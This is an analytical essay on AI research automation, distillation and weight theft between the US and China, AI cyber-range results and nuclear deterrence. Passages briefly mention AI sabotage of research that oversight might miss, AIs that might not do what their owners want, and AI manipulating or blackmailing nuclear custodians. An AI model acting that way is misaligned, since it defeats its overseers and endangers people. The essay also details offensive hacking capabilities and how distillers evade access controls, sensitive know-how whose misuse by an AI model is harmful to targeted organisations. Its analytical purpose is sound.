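Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated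 how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it entirely alone. Claude is not an ideal judge of its own contribution, but lenient grading can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

### Why a share of tasks is not a rate of progress

Anthropic's figure implies only a modest speed-up, because the work that people still do limits how fast research can go. If Claude's 26% took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the share to 52% would raise that limit to about 2.1, while going from 90% to 95% would raise it from 10 to 20. The speed-up can therefore stay modest for a long time as automation rises, then grow quickly as it nears 100%.

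The share can also understate the benefit, because agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Some of that time goes into experiments or checks that a busy person would have skipped, which may speed up research without replacing human hours. But running time only measures activity, so it also includes the hours agents spend on bad ideas.

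OpenAI's staff ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of automation, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and compute may become a tighter constraint.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

The best direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test results, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80%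 of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices. It covers only well-specified tasks. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

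Another explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, which has little to do with automation. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace should stay near its new level, whereas growing automation should keep raising it.

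OpenAI's figures seem to show a sharper change. During pretraining a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's results for 13 models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

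Automation may not be the cause here either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI can clear such a backlog only once, so the next few models should help distinguish this explanation from automation.

A lower loss also does not translate directly into more capable AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

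### What a rival government could see

A government has to rely largely on outside evidence to judge how far a rival has automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes 14 indicators for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. It suggests that outsiders begin with researcher numbers and the use of compute, which they can estimate from public sources. The other judgements in the table are based on what each indicator requires, assuming that the government has no spies in the company and the company publishes nothing.

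| Indicator | Visible to a rival? |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Yes, for released models |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Yes, for released models, but expensive |
| Tests of whether oversight would catch AI sabotage | No |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Yes, for released models |
| Fall in compute needed for a given performance | Roughly |
| Staff views on how much AI helps | No |
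| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | No |
| How researchers divide their time | No |
| Defects in AI-produced work | No |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | No |
| Number and performance of researchers | Numbers roughly, performance hardly |
| How compute is divided among activities | Total roughly, division poorly |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Roughly, from company accounts |
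| What AI may do without human approval | No |

The visible signs of research automation are ambiguous. A company that automates research might lay off researchers because it needs fewer, or keep hiring because each one now achieves more. A rival can find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but it can't easily tell whether the chips are serving customers or running thousands of automated researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats a shift of compute towards running AI internally as a possible sign of automation, but that shift would be hard to see from outside.

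Rivals currently know more than the table suggests because OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their findings. They could stop, and they already withhold some of the most useful details. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Testing released models is also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

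### Is the gap widening as automation rises?

There is good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, although people still supervise the work and make the main decisions. Some evidence also suggests that this has sped up progress, at least at Anthropic, but reasoning training and delayed pretraining could explain part of the speedup. The data do not yet show that automation is widening the capability gap between the United States and China. The gap has grown since 2024, but that growth began with reasoning models, before agents could do much research.

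The lag in months would be slow to show a widening capability gap. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and then improves 1.9 times as fast as before, while the lagging state keeps to its old pace. After a year, the lag is only a little over nine months, well within the range of past estimates, but the capability gap on Epoch's scale has grown from 8 points to about 21. The gap in points is therefore the better measure for detecting the effects of automation.

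The lagging state may speed up too, in which case the gap would grow less. All of the automation figures above come from American companies, so they don't show how much research Chinese laboratories have automated. Edwards and Emberson's 8-point gap is an average for January to May 2026, and Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February, so if automation is going to widen the gap, the first clear evidence should come from the models that both countries release in 2027.

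## How lagging states catch up, and how automation could stop them

Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers to others. Such copying may be part of the reason Chinese AI developers have not fallen further behind American ones despite having far less compute. In AI, diffusion can happen through published research, open-weight models, job changes, distillation, reverse engineering, spying and theft. Nearly all of these channels depend either on people at the leading companies who know how to do the work or on products those companies sell. Full automation could replace those people, and it might give the leader a reason to stop selling its best products.

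### Papers, open models and job changes

The easiest way for a lagging state to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. A paper or product announcement shows competitors that something works and gives them some clues about how. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing on each answer. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson argues that even this made similar systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A follower still needs engineers and chips to build its own version, and it has to rediscover whatever the leader left out.

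An open-weight model gives a lagging state much more, because it is the finished product. According to figures cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), developers openly released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. But a lagging state gets only what developers choose to release. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so open release helps middle powers more than it helps China.

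People who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers omit, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. Confidentiality agreements can protect specific secrets but not general skill. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. Many of them work in the United States and stay, so the figure indicates only the potential flow of knowledge to China. A job change takes months, and what the person knows about the old employer's methods starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

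### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions and trains its own "student" model to give similar answers. The student reproduces the teacher's behaviour, but this doesn't reveal the methods used to develop the teacher. The developer also needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The current dispute is about companies covertly distilling a competitor's model.

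In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

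The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
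| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Some of this growth may reflect better detection. Even so, DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic attributed to it in February.

Distillers can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training and releasing a student model takes longer. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 and K3 came out that July, so if the agencies are right, the whole process took less than seven months.

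Chinese commentators reject the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argues that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, as Tian says, but that does not answer the charge of using fake accounts. Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported a further accusation against Moonshot at the end of September. By then China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

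It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's progress. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the accused companies' AI development, but their evidence is uneven. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Grok 4, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic also campaigns for chip export controls, and if Chinese progress depends on distillation, that progress is not evidence that the controls have failed.

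It would be more informative to see how the lag changes as American companies get better at blocking distillation. If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, the lag should grow. But blocking it everywhere is difficult. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. Martindale notes that conversations resellers have already recorded are even harder to control.

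### Reverse engineering, spying and stolen weights

A follower can also buy a physical product and take it apart. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to keep every chip, phone or robot from reaching another country. Taking a chip apart shows its layout but not how to manufacture it by the million, so catching up this way can take years.

AI may make some reverse engineering faster. In one case Anthropic described, suspected Russian spies who used Claude throughout their operations stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days, they knew the product's architecture, its parts and which suppliers it depended on.

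Espionage can also uncover methods that no product reveals. In 2023, hackers stole details of OpenAI's internal AI development. But the most valuable target is a frontier model's weights, since a thief with enough chips can run the model immediately. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their weights. It cites a five-level security scale whose top level requires withstanding a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. It estimates that AI companies are at levels two to three and that quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to raise them to level four or five.

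### Fewer people with secrets

In a reply to Davidson, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the earlier point that a fully automated laboratory may have no people left who know its secrets. If so, a foreign intelligence service couldn't recruit an employee who understands the new methods or place a human spy on the research team. Kokotajlo also expects that AIs will be easier to keep from leaking secrets than a whole industry of people, and that a project will be harder to hack if its AI is better than the attacker's.

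Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline but suspected that they account for only a small part of diffusion. In Davidson's view, OpenAI did more to spread reasoning models by publishing its results and selling o1 than spies did. But publishing might also stop, because companies allow it partly to attract and keep researchers, and automated researchers don't need that reward.

Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for know-how than for weights. Someone who no longer understands the research may still have access to the computers that store the model, and could copy the weights without understanding them. Full automation would also make the weights more valuable to a thief, because the stolen model could itself do the work of building the next one. Today a thief gets the model but not the thousands of people who know how to do that work. Kokotajlo is also confident that AIs won't leak,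 but this assumes that they do what their owners want.

For now the human routes remain open, because people still supervise the research.

Kokotajlo also argues that the leader's research could become too fast for others to keep up by copying. Suppose a team of people needs six months to take apart a new product and copy it. If the leader's research ran 100 times as fast as it does today, the leader would make 50 years' worth of progress at today's pace in those six months, and the copy would be obsolete before it was finished.

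Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. This is true if both sides have equally good AI, but Kokotajlo had in mind a leader with superintelligence and a follower without it. In the example, a follower whose AI made copying 100 times as fast would be only six months' worth of progress behind when it finished, the same as today. If its AI made copying only ten times as fast, the leader would gain five years' worth of progress while the follower was copying.

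Once they had cleared this up, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed less. Davidson estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that followers might then copy too slowly to keep up, but expected them to obtain roughly equal AI once the explosion slowed down. They still disagreed mainly about whether the leader would have turned its advantage into factories and robots by then. Kokotajlo thought it could do so within months, while Davidson was less sure.

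### Keeping the best model in-house

A leader can make distillation much harder by not selling access to its best model, even if it can't catch the people attempting it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which are not available to the general public. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but an outsider cannot collect millions of answers from a model without access to it.

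The leader would probably still sell some of its AI. Kokotajlo expects it to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second-best, which would be far ahead of anything its rivals could offer. If, for example, the leader uses each model internally for four months before selling it, and distillers then take three months to match it, a follower that depends on distillation is seven months behind. If the leader waits a year instead, the follower is 15 months behind. A follower with strong research of its own would lose less, which is another reason it matters how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

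A company that withholds its best model gives up sales that help pay for chips, and it may lose customers to a competitor. Withholding a model may also offer much less protection if a similar one is on sale. In a letter described by Chen and Zhang, Anthropic warned that distilling its public models could help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner.

As AI gets better at research, though, the leader has a stronger reason to withhold it, because selling access to a more capable model helps rivals more. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, to work on new model designs, and to generate training data. A lagging developer can thus use the leader's model to do research without first training a student model of its own.

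### Why technology might spread anyway

Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default because the leader's companies would want to sell abroad. AI that can't do physical work is most useful in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to supply AI to, say, German manufacturers, which would use it to build better robots in Germany. If the US government blocked these sales, the American companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

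Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort that would hurt the leader's economy in the short run. Davidson thinks it might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chips to advanced AI. If only one company sold AI and it also used that AI to develop new products, it would have good reason to stop its customers from using the AI to copy those products. But if several companies sold equally good AI, one that imposed such a rule might lose business.

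This argument is stronger for products than for AI research. If a German manufacturer builds robots designed by American AI, other companies can study the robots, but the manufacturer does not learn how to train the AI. A lagging state could therefore keep up in manufacturing for some time while falling further behind in AI.

Abiri draws a similar conclusion from past benchmark results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, by a figure Abiri cites, and nearly twelve times its private investment in AI in 2024. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open research and the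 movement of staff, and argues that export controls may even have pushed Chinese companies to innovate. On this view, a country that drops safety rules to get ahead accepts permanent risks for a lead of only months.

These gaps have narrowed partly because of how the tests work. Once the leader gets nearly everything right, its score has little room to rise, so a follower closes the gap just by continuing to improve. Epoch's index, which includes harder tests, doesn't show the same narrowing. Falling costs are also limited evidence that followers are catching up. Reaching the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and only $450,000 in 2022, but by 2022 the leaders were working on better models.

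More importantly, Abiri's evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. It supports the claim that leads last months rather than decades, but adherents of the dominance doctrine think a lead of a few months could be enough to dominate.

### What stolen weights are worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that theft makes a huge lead unlikely, because a rival can always catch up by stealing the leader's model weights. They add that the rival must also be good at using and improving the model. Automation would make that requirement easier to meet because, as they note, AI can supply some of the expertise needed to run a stolen model.

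Even a thief with all the necessary skill would need chips. Suppose a lagging state with a fifth of the leader's compute steals the leader's newest model and gets it running the same day. It now has equally capable AI but can run only a fifth as many copies. In the earlier growth model, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, so the thief would take 2.24 times as long as the leader to reach each later level. It would be back to today's seven-month lag after about 13 months, unless it stole again or copied in other ways.

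Real thefts would take time. If a state needed two months to steal a model and get it running, at today's pace the model would be two months out of date by the time it was running. If the leader were progressing ten times as fast, the stolen model would be behind by the equivalent of 20 months of progress at today's pace. A state that relied on theft would have to steal repeatedly, and the leader would probably have tightened its security after the first theft.

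*AI 2027* (2025) illustrates this in fiction. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain. The stolen model is much better than China's own, but OpenBrain has more compute and already has many copies of Agent-2 working on research, and it soon builds a far stronger successor, Agent-3. The story's plausibility depends on its assumptions about speed, and Kokotajlo has called the scenario an extremely unconfident best guess.

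A single theft would help a lagging state most around the time AI first becomes able to do all the research. A model stolen much earlier could not improve itself without many skilled people, and one stolen much later would be obsolete within weeks. The leader might also be poorly protected at that time, because if the best security takes years to build and the intelligence explosion takes months, the leader would have to rely on the security it already had.

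## Losing military security: cyberattack and nuclear deterrence

If copying and theft do not close the gap in time, the leader can try to turn its better AI into military superiority. Hacking is the fastest route, because an AI system that can break into computer networks is already a weapon, while a missile designed by AI still has to be built in factories. Nuclear deterrence is much harder to overcome, so a leader might be able to black out a nuclear-armed rival's cities long before it could safely invade.

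### AI hackers at the end of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

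AISI later spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted way in for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and none for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

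*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards against hacking were off. Automatic security software protected the machines, but there was no human or AI security team to detect and remove intruders. One Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models could do better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide.

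Twelve successes in a row is also a small sample. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of such a streak. That failure rate matters little in espionage, where the attacker can try again, but it matters a great deal in a military plan that needs many break-ins to work at the same moment. At 78% each, ten independent break-ins would all succeed only 8% of the time.

The results therefore provide little direct evidence about attacks on defended military systems. AISI's models started on a machine connected to the target network, while the most sensitive military networks have no link to the internet, so an attacker must first find a way in. People also monitor military networks, and 15 hours gives them a long time to notice an attack. AISI's models only had to gain control of one group of computers, whereas a military attacker would have to disable the right systems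 at a chosen moment and keep them down until the rest of the operation was over.

AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI puts a model at that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes closer to testing the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence on the first, from real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of those rated "Elite". The best-protected military systems are presumably closer to Elite than to Hard.

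For a lagging state, the speed of improvement is more worrying than any single result. Mythos Preview succeeded in April, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra seven months later, in November. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about that long on average. With that gap, a lagging state's AI would beat the weak network three times in ten while the leader's beat the strong one every time. The lag in hacking may be shorter or longer. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months in 2025 and by less in later tests, but it cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the most recent jumps.

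Better AI also helps defenders find and repair their own flaws. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender that lets an AI change a working system risks breaking it, a risk that an attacker can ignore. At that time nobody had seen attacks increase in step with AI's abilities. Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though all of them exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed much of the rise to free hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. So far, the damage has come mostly from widely available AI, not from a leader using AI that nobody else has.

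### Superiority without defeating nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with new kinds of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and would then decide those rivals' fate.

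Subnuclear dominance would be enough to take away the sovereignty of a middle power that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. It could also hurt a nuclear power, because nuclear threats are more believable in some disputes than in others. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying it out would be so dangerous. The United States later added smaller nuclear weapons and other options short of all-out war. A lagging state that had lost its conventional options would have to rely on nuclear threats again. It could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but hardly to stop a week of blackouts or the seizure of a disputed island.

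James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, accepts that AI could bring gains of this limited kind. He compares them, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, to Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The greatest danger would come from a leader that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its rival's communications, surveillance and targeting. The leader's conventional forces would then have a large advantage, at least for a while.

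If both sides had equally good AI, neither could be sure that its own systems hadn't been compromised. Both would then have less confidence in any complicated operation, which Fearon suggests could instead be a mild force for peace. Fearon also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, but this is less reassuring if only the attacker has the better AI.

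### What it takes to defeat a second strike

A state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a second-strike capability protects even a weak state. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be nearly helpless.

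Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid a stronger opponent. A government fighting for its survival will often care more than the government trying to remove it.

A leader that wanted to escape this situation would have to succeed in three tasks:

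1. Destroy most of the rival's weapons before launch. It would have to find submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them all at almost the same time.
2. Stop launch orders from reaching the weapons that survive. Hacking might do this, but the rival could restore its communications, so the leader would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government quickly.
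3. Intercept whatever the rival still manages to launch.

Stopping most of the rival's warheads would not be enough to protect the leader's cities. If the rival launches 200 surviving warheads and the leader's defences stop 95% of them, ten get through, and each could devastate a city. The table shows other cases, assuming that the defence has the same independent chance of stopping each warhead.

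| Warheads launched | Average getting through a 95% defence | Chance that at least one does | Average getting through a 99% defence | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | almost 100% | 2 | 87% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.1 | 10% |

To have a 90% chance of stopping all 200 warheads, the leader would need a defence with a 99.95% chance of stopping each one. But the tasks reinforce one another. A defence with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead is unreliable against 200 but fairly reliable against ten, so a leader could become dangerous by doing quite well at all three tasks without being perfect at any.

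The average number of surviving warheads can be misleading, because warheads on the same submarine survive or are lost together. Suppose a lagging state has four submarines at sea with 12 warheads each, and the leader has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine before it fires. On average 2.4 warheads survive, but the leader has an 81% chance of destroying all 48 and a 19% chance of facing at least 12. Even with a missile defence that stops 95% of warheads, it would run about a 9% risk of losing a city. Whether any government would accept that risk depends on what it expects to happen if it does not attack. The interceptors could also fail together, since a flaw that lets one missile through may let them all through.

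### Could superintelligence do it?

Aschenbrenner believes the leader in AI could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent at every stage. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage land-based weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues more tentatively list some of the same possibilities, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide and a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back. They add that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so the decisive weapon could be one that nobody has thought of yet.

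Fearon disagrees, and like Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025), he expects countermeasures to preserve deterrence. He mainly argues that every method of undermining deterrence has several possible countermeasures, many of them available to a state without advanced AI.

| The leader's method | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Making the ocean transparent | Keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai |
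| Tracking mobile launchers | Build many decoys and move launchers at random |
| Hacking the command system | Isolate it more strictly and use codes printed on paper |
| Near-perfect missile defence | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that are not missiles |

Russia has already adopted the last of these answers. It has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences.

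Fearon also argues that an attacker could not be confident that a first strike on a nuclear power would succeed. The strike would happen once, under conditions nobody could rehearse, and would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, so even a very capable AI would have no real data from which to estimate the chance of success. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data to find every target may be a problem no computer could solve.

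Someone who holds Aschenbrenner's view could reply that the leader can rehearse much of this. It could follow a rival's submarines for months in peacetime, checking daily that it still knew where they were. It could fire at its own test missiles, and it could break into a command network and see whether anybody noticed. Only the final, simultaneous attack would be unrehearsed. The countermeasures in the table also take time, and the lagging state must first know that it has a problem. It would not move its submarines to a lake, for example, if it believed they were already undetectable.

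But the lagging state doesn't have to know which method the leader will use. If it spreads its weapons across submarines, trucks, aircraft and less conventional systems, no single breakthrough will expose all of them, and the leader can never be sure that it has found the last one. Every part of the leader's plan would have to work, because a few surviving weapons would be enough for deterrence.

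Fearon compares appeals to unimaginable inventions to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no one can plan for it. This is a fair complaint about the debate, but it does not make such inventions unlikely. Fearon concedes one exception, which is that if AI could reliably manipulate or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, it is unclear what anyone could do, though by then the weapons might not be the most urgent problem.

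Fearon's argument is the stronger one for leads of the size that exist today. None of the 2026 hacking results come close to showing that AI can reach isolated command systems, and hacking cannot sink a submarine. The argument is weaker if the leader has superintelligence for years while its rival does not, because the rival would have to develop countermeasures with much worse AI.

### Sudden change and slow hardware

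According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a leader can gain a decisive military advantage only if it undermines nuclear deterrence and its military capability rises very suddenly. If that capability rose gradually, rivals could build up their own AI and keep rough parity, or interfere with the leader's project before it was finished.

The two conditions are hard to meet together. A new hacking method can appear overnight, but it would probably not disarm a nuclear power on its own. Sensors that cover an ocean, or thousands of interceptors, might help to disarm one, but the leader would have to build, test and install them first. Fearon adds that armed forces must make thousands of further decisions before they can use a new technology, and that people with different interests dispute many of those decisions.

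Whether a weapon leaves the lagging state vulnerable depends on three lengths of time. Let D be the time the leader needs to deploy it after designing it. Let L be the time before the lagging state understands the threat, and C the time it then needs to deploy a countermeasure. The lagging state is vulnerable for

L + C − D

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. They assume that the lagging state understands each threat only when its own AI catches up, seven months after the leader's.

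| Weapon | D | L | C | Months of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hacking method | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Ocean sensor network, ordinary factories | 60 | 7 | 24 | 0 |
| Ocean sensor network, leader has robot factories | 12 | 7 | 24 | 19 |

In the second case the lagging state has its countermeasure ready after 31 months, more than two years before the sensors work. The lagging state might start even earlier, because a project that size is hard to hide from satellites and spies. In the third case only the leader builds five times as fast, which opens a gap of more than a year and a half. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on an industrial explosion as well as an intelligence explosion. If both states had such factories, C would fall too and much of the gap would close.

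The leader's advantage in AI may also be temporary, as in the earlier growth model, and a temporary lead is more useful for hacking than for a building project that takes five years. A lagging nuclear power is therefore most likely to lose control of its networks first, and its deterrent could stay intact for years.

### Real vulnerability and the fear of it

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends as much on leaders' beliefs about AI as on what AI can do. Governments act on their beliefs about their weapons, and those beliefs may be wrong, so a state may panic when it is safe or stay calm when it is exposed.

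A government that wrongly fears a disarming strike might build more warheads, keep them ready to launch at short notice, give local commanders permission to fire, or automate launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. It would make retaliation more certain if a strike killed the leadership, but it could also start a war over a false alarm that a person would have recognised. The same fear could lead a state to attack the leader's AI programme.

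A government that doesn't know it is vulnerable may refuse a demand it is no longer strong enough to resist. Rendall and colleagues describe how a state could enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its forces. The leader would know about the break-in but could not reveal it without letting the lagging state fix the flaw and shut the hackers out. Both governments could therefore enter the crisis expecting to win.

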